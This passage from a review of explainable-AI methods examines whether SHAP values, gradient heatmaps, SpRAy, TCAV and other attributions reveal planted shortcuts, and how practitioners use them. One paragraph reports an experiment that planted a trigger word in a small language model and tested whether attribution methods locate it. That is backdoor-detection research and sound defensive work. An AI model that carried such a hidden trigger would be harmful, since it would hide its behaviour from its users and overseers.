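A perfect rule would score 1 on both. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "rises" scores 1 and 0, so guessing always gives a total of 1. The theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear method can do better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The two income models show the main idea of the proof. A rule that uses only the score must treat them alike. If it outputs "rises" with probability *p*, it is right about model A with probability *p* and about model B with probability 1 − *p*, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The full proof constructs such a pair for any two behaviours by adjusting the outputs between the input's neighbourhood and the baseline. Linearity extends the result to models with more features.

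The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously near the input and that some of the baseline's values lie outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that have either behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Sufficiently large neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models do not. The theorem also doesn't cover the lender's original model, because its three features are yes-or-no.

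So a positive score doesn't show that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero can be as misleading for other models as it was for the lender's. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. Plain gradients are perfectly reliable for such questions if the changes are small enough, but they too can fail for larger changes.

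### Running the model again

For the income models, one extra run at an income of 60 answers the question, since model A gives 11 and model B gives 9. Direct evaluation does better because it depends only on the model's behaviour at the inputs in question, whereas the score also depends on its behaviour at the baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough when nobody knows where to look. Suppose a feature can move by up to δ, and the output never changes faster than *L* per unit. The user wants to know whether the output stays constant or changes by at least ε somewhere in that range. They try *n* random values and conclude that the output depends on the feature if any run gives a different result. This never raises a false alarm. If the output does change by ε at some point, it must also differ from the original within a distance of ε/*L* on either side, so the probability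 of detecting the change is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))*ⁿ*

With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect the change 92% of the time. The formula assumes that the change isn't at the very end of the range. If it is, only one side counts, and the user needs about 11 runs for the same detection rate.

The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features may have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate of 90%. The same reasoning gives over 20 million in the worst case, where the change is in a corner of the range. They also prove that no other way of choosing the runs can do much better for every model of this kind. Direct evaluation is therefore practical mainly when the tester has a specific edit in mind, such as removing a source tag from a photograph, which takes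 one extra run.

### Do ordinary models behave this badly?

The theorem is about the worst case, because specificity and sensitivity are the lowest values over all the models in a class, and a few strange models can pull them down. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that training might favour simpler models, for which the scores are more useful. They prove one result about averages. For a curve drawn at random from a family of simple curves, and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

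Experiments also tested attribution methods on neural networks, with ten networks trained on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. One task was to tell whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and the other was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, where each pixel counted as a feature, every method did about as well as guessing.

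These results are weaker evidence against SHAP than they seem. For the first task, the researchers predicted an increase if the score was above a cut-off, without considering whether the feature's value was above or below average. But a SHAP value changes sign with the feature's value, as it did for high and low incomes in the lender's model. The rule could therefore do no better than guessing even on a linear model, where dividing the score by the value's distance from the average gives the exact slope. This may also be why integrated gradients worked better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since no value can then be below the baseline. The researchers took the rule from published applications, so the experiment does show that a common way of reading the scores is unreliable.

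The theorem also concerns the scores of one input. At incomes of 40, 50 and 60, model A's scores are 3, 4 and 5, and model B's are 5, 4 and 3. A plot of scores against income would distinguish the two models, but averaging would not, because the signed mean and the absolute mean over those three incomes are 4 for both models.

### Newer results and proposed repairs

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation of one prediction reveals about the model's other predictions. They start with all functions of a given type that give the same output for the input being explained. They call an explanation informative if the subset of these functions that share it is less complex than the full set, where complexity is measured in a standard way, by how well a set of functions can fit random labels.

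By this definition, SHAP values are informative about decision trees of limited depth but not about trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values of an input depend only on the overall average and on outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with it. A deep enough tree can give almost any outputs on other inputs and still have the same SHAP values. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but informative about those whose slopes are limited and change slowly. An anchor without exceptions is informative about any type of model, because it shows that the model makes the same decision throughout a region.

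Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single predictions are unsuitable for auditing unless the developer also guarantees that the model is simple or that the explanation holds for nearby inputs. This seems too strong if the goal is to find which features drive a prediction. Their definition makes most counterfactual explanations of complex models uninformative, even those showing that changing one feature reverses a decision. Such a change reveals little about other inputs, but it proves that the model relies on that feature for this input.

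Other researchers have tried to repair SHAP. *The Explanation Game* (2025) gives an example in which the only features that influence a prediction have SHAP values of exactly zero, while features without influence have nonzero values. This does not contradict Bhattacharjee and colleagues' theorem, which requires zeros for every combination, not just for one input. Létoffé and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, propose a new definition that avoids the known failures of this kind. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes corrected scores that are zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant to the prediction.

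In this line of work, a feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. Income is irrelevant to the lender's refusal in this sense, for the same reason that it is not in the anchor. The corrected scores can therefore be used to answer much the same question as an anchor.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit, which arises when developers retrain a model. If two features carry nearly the same information, the model may rely more on the first after one training run and more on the second after another. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between runs. The only stable alternative is to declare a tie, so no method can rank every pair of features while being both faithful and stable. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings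 in 68%.

They recommend averaging the importance scores of at least 25 separately trained models, which reduces reversals to below 1%. This is sensible for a scientist who wants to learn about the data but wrong for an auditor, because the model in use may rely heavily on just one of the two features.

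## Experiments with planted cues

Researchers can plant a cue to measure how often explanations reveal a shortcut. They add a feature to the training data that predicts the label but is unrelated to the task, train models on the altered data, and confirm by editing inputs that the models rely on the cue. Then they check whether an explanation reveals it. They also need comparison models that don't rely on the cue, because otherwise a method that highlighted the cue in every model would look perfect.

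### The spurious score

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in three image collections: hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared in only one class, such as the pre-puberty group of the hand X-rays.

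To check reliance, the researchers took inputs that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the cue's class *j*. They added the cue and counted how many of these inputs the model then assigned to *j*:

spurious score = P( *f*(*x* with cue) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* )

For example, if adding the tag to 200 such X-rays makes a model classify 180 of them as pre-puberty, the model's spurious score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class. These cut-offs exclude models that rely moderately on a cue, which may be common in practice and harder to detect.

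### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues then compared heatmaps in three ways.

| Measure | What it compares | Desirable result |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | The heatmap of a model that relies on the cue, for an input with the cue, and an ideal heatmap that highlights only the cue | High similarity |
| Unknown cue | The heatmaps of a model that relies on the cue and a normal model, for an input without the cue | Low similarity |
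| False alarm | The heatmaps of the same two models, for an input with the cue | Low similarity |

The second measure covers an auditor who doesn't suspect the cue and inspects only inputs that lack it. If the two models' heatmaps look alike on those inputs, the auditor has no reason for concern. The third covers an auditor who sees the cue highlighted and wants to know whether the model relies on it.

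The similarity index is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The researchers treat values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. For the hand X-rays, the averages were:

| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
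| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown cue | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when it was present, but none of them clearly revealed the blur. For the stripes, similarity to the ideal heatmap ranged from 0.59 to 0.89, according to an appendix. These figures are less certain because the same tables give much higher values for the blur than the paper's main comparison does.

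The false alarms are more worrying. The heatmaps of normal models still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal heatmap for the tag, not far below the values for models that relied on the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it.

Adebayo and colleagues' second measure doesn't establish their other conclusion, that heatmaps can't reveal an unknown cue. On their scale, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the two models' heatmaps were only weakly similar, so the heatmaps did differ. Whether the difference is informative depends on how similar the heatmaps of two normal models are, which the paper doesn't report.

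The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV, which scores concepts that a user chooses, detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when they tested for them. It gave no false positives for normal models. But when they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist, the scores did not differ significantly between normal models and models that relied on a cue. The second, a variant of TCAV, finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

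The other kind ranks training images by how strongly they influence a prediction. When a model relied on a tag, training images with tags had more influence on its prediction for an X-ray with a tag. To notice this, an auditor has to pick an X-ray with a tag and recognise what the top-ranked images have in common. A standard quality check can be misleading here, because it counts how many of the top images belong to the correct class, and this number rose when the model relied on a cue.

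### Explainer Divergence Scores

People might be unable to see evidence of a cue in an explanation, so Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human auditor with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier to predict which kind of model an explanation came from, using explanations from 70 models of each kind. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, so 50% is no better than guessing.

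The score has a basis in information theory. A perfect detector's average loss, in bits, would be 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model differ. Real detectors were rarely good enough for this relation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

They used two collections of computer-drawn shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the cue. The scores, in percent, were:

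| Explanation | dSprites: square | Stripe | Noise | 3dshapes: square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 79.9 | 83.1 | 71.7 | 100 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| Influential training images | 88.7 | 88.1 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 86.7 | 70.3 |
| Extracted concepts | 71.5 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 59.5 | 72.0 | 56.9 |

On 3dshapes, the detector was at least 98% accurate even when given heatmaps of images that lacked the cue and belonged to other classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw no sign of the cue when they looked at these heatmaps.

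They also showed that the earlier measures can be hard to interpret. In a test with artificial explanations, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, and ideal heatmaps scored 1. The Explainer Divergence Scores were 51% for the noise and 82% for the ideal heatmaps.

This is a good answer to the claim that the explanations contain no evidence of an unknown cue. But the detector had learned from 140 models trained with or without the cue, so it was not detecting an unknown one. An auditor normally has only one model. An auditor who already suspected a particular cue could test for it more easily by adding it to some inputs and looking at the outputs than by training 140 models. The detector may also have picked up side effects of training on altered images, which would not help anyone identify the cue.

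### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether heatmaps distinguish a watermark a model has learned to use from one it has not. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped predict the label. In the second, it appeared in 50% of each, so it did not help. The third had no watermarks. For each version they trained 25 neural networks, using five splits of the data with five random starting points each.

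They then tested every network on new pictures from all three versions. The average AUCs were:

| Watermarks in training | Test: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Test: 50% of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50% of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The test photographs differed between columns only in their watermarks, so the fall from 0.92 to 0.79 in the first row shows that those networks relied on the watermark. The networks in the second row did equally well wherever the watermarks were.

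Next, Clark and colleagues made a copy of every test picture with a watermark and explained both versions. They used integrated gradients, two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP values from gradients, and deconvolution, an older method that passes signals back through the network. For each heatmap they calculated

relative importance = (average importance of the watermark's pixels) / (average importance of all pixels)

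The value was typically about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, regardless of which pictures the network was trained on. The table shows the percentage of variation in relative importance that each factor explained.

| Method | Watermark present or absent | Training: 80/20 or 50/50 | Training: all three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 2 | 31 |
| Integrated gradients | 64 | 2 | 11 |
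| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 2 | 10 |
| LRP-ε | 67 | 3 | 8 |
| LRP-αβ | 54 | 3 | 15 |

For an auditor, the most important comparison is between the 80/20 networks, which used the watermark as a shortcut, and the 50/50 networks, which did not. Every method's heatmaps correctly gave the watermark more importance in the 80/20 networks, but this difference accounted for at most 3% of the variation. The percentages in the last column are higher because the heatmaps gave the watermark the most importance in networks trained without any watermarks.

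The watermark was always at the top centre of the picture, so for the 80/20 networks its absence, which indicated a cat, was as informative as its presence. The heatmaps highlighted that area only when the watermark was there, but they should have highlighted it in both cases if they showed what a network had learned. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

Clark and colleagues conclude that heatmaps mainly reflect salience, or how much a part of the picture stands out. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, also highlighted the watermark, as did pixel brightness. A second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, changed the lightness of whole pictures instead. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whether or not lightness had predicted the label in training. The fifth,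 deconvolution, behaved as an explanation should, giving altered lightness extra importance only in networks that had learned to use it.

### Bright pixels and suppressors

Part of the effect comes from how software stores colours. Clark and colleagues repeated the watermark experiment with an inverted code, in which 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures looked the same and the networks were as accurate as before. However, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave the watermark area less importance when the bright watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for the 80/20 and 50/50 networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark.

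Some of these methods give little or no importance to pixels with a value near zero, as integrated gradients does with an all-zero baseline. The researchers used default settings, including an all-zero baseline for Gradient SHAP, so a better baseline might have reduced the error. They also dropped the signs of the scores. A signed heatmap might have distinguished the shortcut by showing whether the watermark counted towards "dog".

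The watermark in the 50/50 collection could also have been a suppressor, like age in the blood-pressure example. Suppose it adds 0.4 to fur with a brightness of 0.3. The network receives 0.7 and has to subtract 0.4 to recover the fur's original brightness. It can learn this amount from parts of the watermark that cover plain background. The watermark then affects the calculation even though it is equally common on cats and dogs. An attribution method may therefore highlight the watermark, and someone who mistook it for a shortcut and stopped the network from using it could make the network less accurate.

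However, suppression doesn't explain the main result. If it did, the watermark would have received more importance in the 50/50 networks than in networks trained without watermarks, but it received less.

Combining the heatmaps of many pictures did not correct the error. Clark and colleagues used singular value decomposition on the heatmaps of all 1,440 watermarked test pictures to find the pattern that accounts for the most variation among them. The watermark was clearly visible in this pattern for all five methods and all three kinds of training. Aggregation can cancel errors that differ from picture to picture, but here the error was nearly the same in every picture. This is a serious problem for class-level summaries, because a summary of a thousand pictures looks like much stronger evidence than one heatmap.

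Clark and colleagues' definition of an important feature is open to objection because it requires the feature to be associated with the label. If importance instead means reliance, a heatmap is correct when it highlights any feature that changes the output. The AUC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when watermarks appeared on half the pictures, so the unfamiliar watermark probably did change their outputs. The objection is weaker for the 50/50 networks, whose performance did not depend on where the watermarks were. Settling it would require measuring how much each picture's score changed when the watermark was added, as the spurious score does for decisions.

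### Heatmaps that did respond to training

Clark and colleagues present their experiment as a test of what people have concluded from the source tag on horse photographs. Their results undermine the idea that a highlighted tag is itself evidence of a shortcut, but not the finding about the horse classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that finding by removing and adding the tag, so it would hold even if the heatmap had highlighted the tag only because the tag was conspicuous.

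A visible tag doesn't always dominate a heatmap either. In the horse case, only one of the two models' heatmaps highlighted it. The tag was in a corner, whereas the watermark on the cat and dog images took up 12% of the pixels. But the two horse models were of very different kinds, so we can't tell how much of the difference between their heatmaps was due to what they had learned.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison, using images of shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In one dataset, every object appeared equally often on every background. In the other, the background helped to predict the object. For convolutional networks, about 95% of the attribution fell on the object after training on the balanced dataset, compared with about 50% after training on the unbalanced one. For vision transformers, the share fell from about 70% to between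 49% and 58%.

Both studies included integrated gradients, so the method alone can't explain why heatmaps responded to training in one and barely in the other. The strength of the shortcut may matter. When a watermark appears on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, a network can classify more accurately by also using the animal's features, but it gains little from using the object when the background nearly always matches it. The results for the unbalanced collection also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of more than 20 percentage points for the convolutional networks.

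### Sorting images by shortcut with SpRAy

Many methods for repairing a model need group labels, which record both the class of each training image and whether it contains the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could supply these labels by clustering heatmaps. This test is stricter than checking for a suspicious cluster, because the clusters have to separate the images correctly.

The experiments used nine versions of five datasets. Eight of the versions had 1,000 images each for training and validation. In the symmetric versions, 490 images of one class lacked the shortcut and 10 had it, and the numbers were reversed in the other class. In the asymmetric versions, half the images in one class had the shortcut, and the other class had 490 images without it and 10 with it. The ninth version was the ovarian follicle dataset, in which size is a natural shortcut.

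SpRAy produced usable labels for five of the nine versions. The table shows the percentage of images in each SpRAy group that belonged there. The follicle groups were closer in size than the others, so for them, the last column shows the two smaller groups.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Common groups | Rare groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares, symmetric | Brightness of the background | 100, 99.8 | 100, 81.8 |
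| Coloured squares, asymmetric | Brightness of the background | 99.2, 98.4, 99.8 | 100 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | Opacity of a watermark | 99.1, 99.4 | 20.0, 58.3 |
| Tissue samples, asymmetric | Colour cast of the hospital | 71.3, 64.5, 99.8 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | Size | 87.3, 96.5 | 76.1, 63.4 |

SpRAy worked well for the squares, where the shortcut was simple and easy to see. For the smiling faces, it assigned 30 images to one rare group, but only six belonged there. This task was harder than separating images with a tag from images without one, because the watermark appeared on every face and varied only in opacity.

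SpRAy failed completely on both versions of a dataset about blond hair. The intended shortcut was gender, which involves many visual traits at once, but SpRAy often grouped the faces by background colour. In the symmetric version of the tissue-sample dataset, it picked out a few images with a black bar across them and missed the hospitals' colour casts.

These failures are not all due to SpRAy. The classifiers for blond hair relied on gender less than most of the others relied on their shortcuts, and clustering explanations can't reveal a feature that a model hardly uses. The background colour and the black bar may have been real shortcuts that nobody had planted, but Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features and could not check. SpRAy's failure on the tissue samples is clearer, because that classifier was right about only 9% of the images in its worst group and must have depended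 heavily on the colour cast.

Even the successes depended on manual work and prior knowledge. Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps. They also had to try many settings, especially the choice of network layer to explain, and they knew what they were looking for. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without this knowledge would have found the same groups.

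Errors in SpRAy's labels weakened the repairs. For the tissue samples in the table, three of the four repair methods that needed labels raised average group accuracy from 75.4% to between 81% and 82% with the true labels, but only to about 77% with SpRAy's. For the follicles, a method that penalises sensitivity to the shortcut raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's. On the symmetric squares, the same method reached higher accuracy with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones (86.8% against 79.6%), although the two sets were almost identical. The validation data contained only two images from each rare group, so which final model was selected depended partly on chance.

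Retraining with counterfactual images needs no group labels, and it gave the best result on four of the five datasets in the table. But it had an advantage because a second model, trained on balanced data, checked the images in place of a human expert. Bender is also one of the method's developers.

### Synthetic benchmarks

Researchers can also generate all of the data, rather than planting a cue in real data, and sometimes build the model by hand. Most of Lee and colleagues' tests use small networks with known formulas, such as one in which one feature cancels the effect of another. Such tests can expose mistakes in software. One popular program for the DeepLIFT method applied a step of the calculation in the wrong place and gave credit to features that had no effect on the classification. Correcting the mistake reduced the program's average error from 62.9 to 0.

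Lee and colleagues also planted a cue in a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, by training it to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They scored explanations by how concentrated the attribution was on that word, with 1 as a perfect score. Deleting one part of the prompt at a time scored 1.00, sampled Shapley values 0.67, LIME 0.37, Kernel SHAP 0.14 and integrated gradients 0.04. Deletion, the simplest intervention, worked best, which is unsurprising for a model whose response depends on a single word. No method scored above 0.08 on a second version of the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably.

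In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) use interventions to define the correct explanation. Their images are silhouettes of computer-drawn birds, and the importance of a part, such as the wings, is the change in the model's output when that part is removed. The underlying bird dataset includes training images with missing parts, so an edited bird stays within the training distribution. They turn the silhouettes into time series by measuring the distance from the centre to each point of the outline. For tabular data, they lower one feature by a small step. They tested nine explanation methods and report significant limitations.

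Defining importance only by the model's outputs gives the true importance even if the model is inaccurate, but it favours some methods over others. In tabular data, changing a feature slightly measures something close to a slope, while a SHAP value compares the input with an average, so a correctly calculated SHAP value can still count as wrong. If either of two parts is enough to identify a bird, removing just one changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero. A low score on a benchmark that uses this definition may therefore mean that the method measures a different kind of importance.

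### From planted cues to natural ones

Planted cues are usually simple, and researchers typically plant one at a time and make it a strong predictor of the label. Natural shortcuts may be weaker, overlap with legitimate features or consist of many small traits, such as signs of a particular hospital across an X-ray. The results for blur and gender suggest that detection is worse for such features, but they can't show how much worse, because nobody has a representative sample of natural shortcuts.

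Visible cues can also make a method look better than it is. A method whose heatmaps highlight whatever stands out will pass a test with a bright tag, even if the heatmaps don't depend on what the model has learned. Clark and colleagues recommend benchmarks in which the important features don't stand out from their surroundings.

Researchers also know only about the cues they planted. If a model has learned another shortcut from the original data, they will mark an explanation as wrong for revealing it. This may have happened with the background colours of the faces.

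About half the models in these experiments rely on the planted cue, but the proportion of models in real use that rely on such cues is unknown. Suppose a detector is right for 80% of the models that rely on a cue and 80% of those that don't, roughly as with the dSprites heatmaps. If only 10% of the models in use rely on a cue, the detector will raise correct alarms for 8% of all models and false alarms for 18%, so more than two thirds of its alarms will be false.

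## Studies of people using explanations

An explanation can contain evidence of a fault that people miss. Cardozo and colleagues' trained detector could identify models with a planted cue from heatmaps in which the researchers saw no sign of it. So researchers also have to test explanations on people. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, distinguish between whether people find a fault and how quickly they find it. They note that earlier evaluations mostly ignored speed. Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList experiment had a time limit, but studies of explanations have usually measured ratings, correct answers or opinions rather than speed.

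### What practitioners use explanations for

According to Idahl and colleagues, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) found that engineers and scientists were the main users of explanations and used them to debug models. In 2020, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten developers in fields such as medicine, finance and retail for *Summarize with Caution*. All ten ranked features by their average attribution at some point in their work, normally by the absolute mean. They used the ranking to get a general idea of a model, check that the top features made sense, choose features for closer study and describe the model to colleagues.

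The developers knew that the ranking had weaknesses. Some pointed out that it neglects rare features with large effects, and one called it "somewhat arbitrary" but still good enough to show whether a model relies on reasonable features. These ten developers may know more than most users, because the researchers recruited partly from people who had written about explanation software or contributed to it. Checking the top features also only works if people question the ones that don't make sense.

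### Data scientists and planted errors

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and one of two tools. Five used plots of SHAP values, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, so people can read its behaviour directly from the curves.

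The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For one, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, to imitate careless handling of missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at 38.

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers asked a question about each one and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as success. Four of the 11 noticed the missing-value problem, and only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three names. Yet participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". People can thus see evidence of a fault and explain it away. Every participant worked with a tool, so the study can't show whether the tools helped.

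The team then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw correct plots. The rest saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The rearranged plots lowered people's confidence in the model, but did not significantly change how many voiced suspicions or how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Across all groups, only 18% gave the model a low rating for readiness. People with GAM plots read them more accurately than people with SHAP plots and found the work less demanding.

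### Practice with a single fault

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, studied the missing-value problem again, this time with a comparison group. They randomly assigned 80 online workers to four groups of 20. Three groups saw explanations, and the fourth saw only the model's predictions. For each question, participants looked at scatter plots covering 1,000 people's records and decided whether the model's training data contained the error. Everyone answered 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions without feedback.

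The researchers also trained a classifier to answer the same questions from the same information. Its accuracy indicates how much evidence an explanation contains, whether or not people notice it. The results, in percent correct, were:

| Information | Classifier, 1 record | Classifier, 1,000 records | People, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 63.2 | 100 | 67.4 |
| GAM | 64.8 | 100 | 64.4 |
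| LIME | 55.2 | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| Predictions only | 57.5 | 67.3 | 40.7 |

The SHAP and GAM groups did significantly better than the other two, which did no better than chance. LIME probably hides the error because its local linear fit smooths out a jump at one age.

The classifier's results strongly support looking at many explanations together. With one SHAP explanation, it did only slightly better than with one prediction. With ten explanations it reached 84%, and with 100 it was almost perfect. But people given SHAP plots with enough evidence to answer every question still got about a third of the answers wrong.

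LIME worked better for a different task. In a separate study of 80 people, Chen and colleagues asked participants to judge whether raising a given feature would raise the model's output. Participants given LIME scores were right 69.4% of the time, compared with 41.4% for those given SHAP values and 48.6% for those given no explanation. This fits Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that SHAP values can't be used to answer such questions in general. Which method helps people most therefore depends on what they are trying to find out.

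### Heatmaps and dog breeds

Results for images are less encouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell.

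The study tested a sound model and models with four kinds of fault. Three of the faults were a final layer reset to random values, training on random labels, and having to classify breeds that were not in the training data. Participants rejected the models with these faults, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. This was a sensible way to judge them, and Idahl and colleagues point out that ordinary performance measures are enough to detect faults such as the reset layer.

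The fourth model had learned to recognise each breed by its background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees. This is the case where an explanation could be most useful, because a model with such a shortcut can give correct answers. The average ratings depended heavily on the type of heatmap:

| Heatmap | Sound model | Background model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
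| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Most participants said that the background model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended selling the model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from heatmaps and rely mainly on predictions. That seems too pessimistic for gradients and SmoothGrad, where the shortcut lowered the average rating by more than 1.5 points. But the study compared the heatmaps only with one another, not with predictions alone, and the artificial backgrounds in the test photographs may have made people suspicious even without a heatmap.

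The blinded study of 200 people that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2022 added a group that saw only predictions. About half the participants had trained a model before, and about a quarter had no familiarity with machine learning. The researchers told some of them, chosen at random, that the model might rely on an irrelevant cue. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, with the help of SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores for named concepts, influential training images or no explanation. The median ratings were:

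| Explanation | Not told: sound model | Not told: faulty model | Told: sound model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues call a method effective if participants using it rejected the faulty model. They conclude that no method was effective for people who had not been warned, and that only TCAV was effective for those who had, provided the cue was visible. The median fell below 3 only in that case.

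The medians also support a milder reading, that SmoothGrad and TCAV helped people tell the faulty model from the sound one. Among people who had no warning, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, and the researchers mark these results as statistically significant. The sound model kept its median of 4 with SmoothGrad and TCAV. The influential images lowered its rating too, which suggests general distrust.

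The warning seems to have made the TCAV users stricter but no better at telling the two models apart, because their median ratings for both fell by one point and the gap stayed the same. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to confirm this. An auditor usually has only one model to accept or reject, and might still let a faulty model go into use after rating it 3.

### Four rankings instead of one

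Okeson and colleagues tested whether developers would understand a model better if they saw more than one summary of its SHAP values. They ranked features by the absolute mean and three other measures: the full range of scores, a "typical range" that leaves out the top and bottom 5% of scores, and the top-three share.

They first compared the rankings on two models. One predicted income from the Adult census data, which Kaur and colleagues had also used. Capital loss came eighth by absolute mean but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. Capital gain had a higher absolute mean than weekly working hours (0.73 against 0.43), but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. The other model used data from NHANES, an American health survey, to predict the risk of death. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large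 range, but only the white count had a large typical range. The red count's large range may therefore come from a few outliers.

Seven of the ten developers from the interviews then took part in hour-long sessions. Each saw a notebook with the usual ranking, then one with all four rankings. Both times, the researchers asked what the model had learned, how the participant would explain this to a non-expert and what they would do next to debug the model. The study therefore compares each person's answers for the first notebook with their answers for the second.

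Five of the seven looked for features whose position differed between rankings and treated them as leads to investigate. One traced capital gain's high position to outliers in the data. Another followed up the top-three ranking and found patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is implausibly low and probably meant the values were missing or mistyped.

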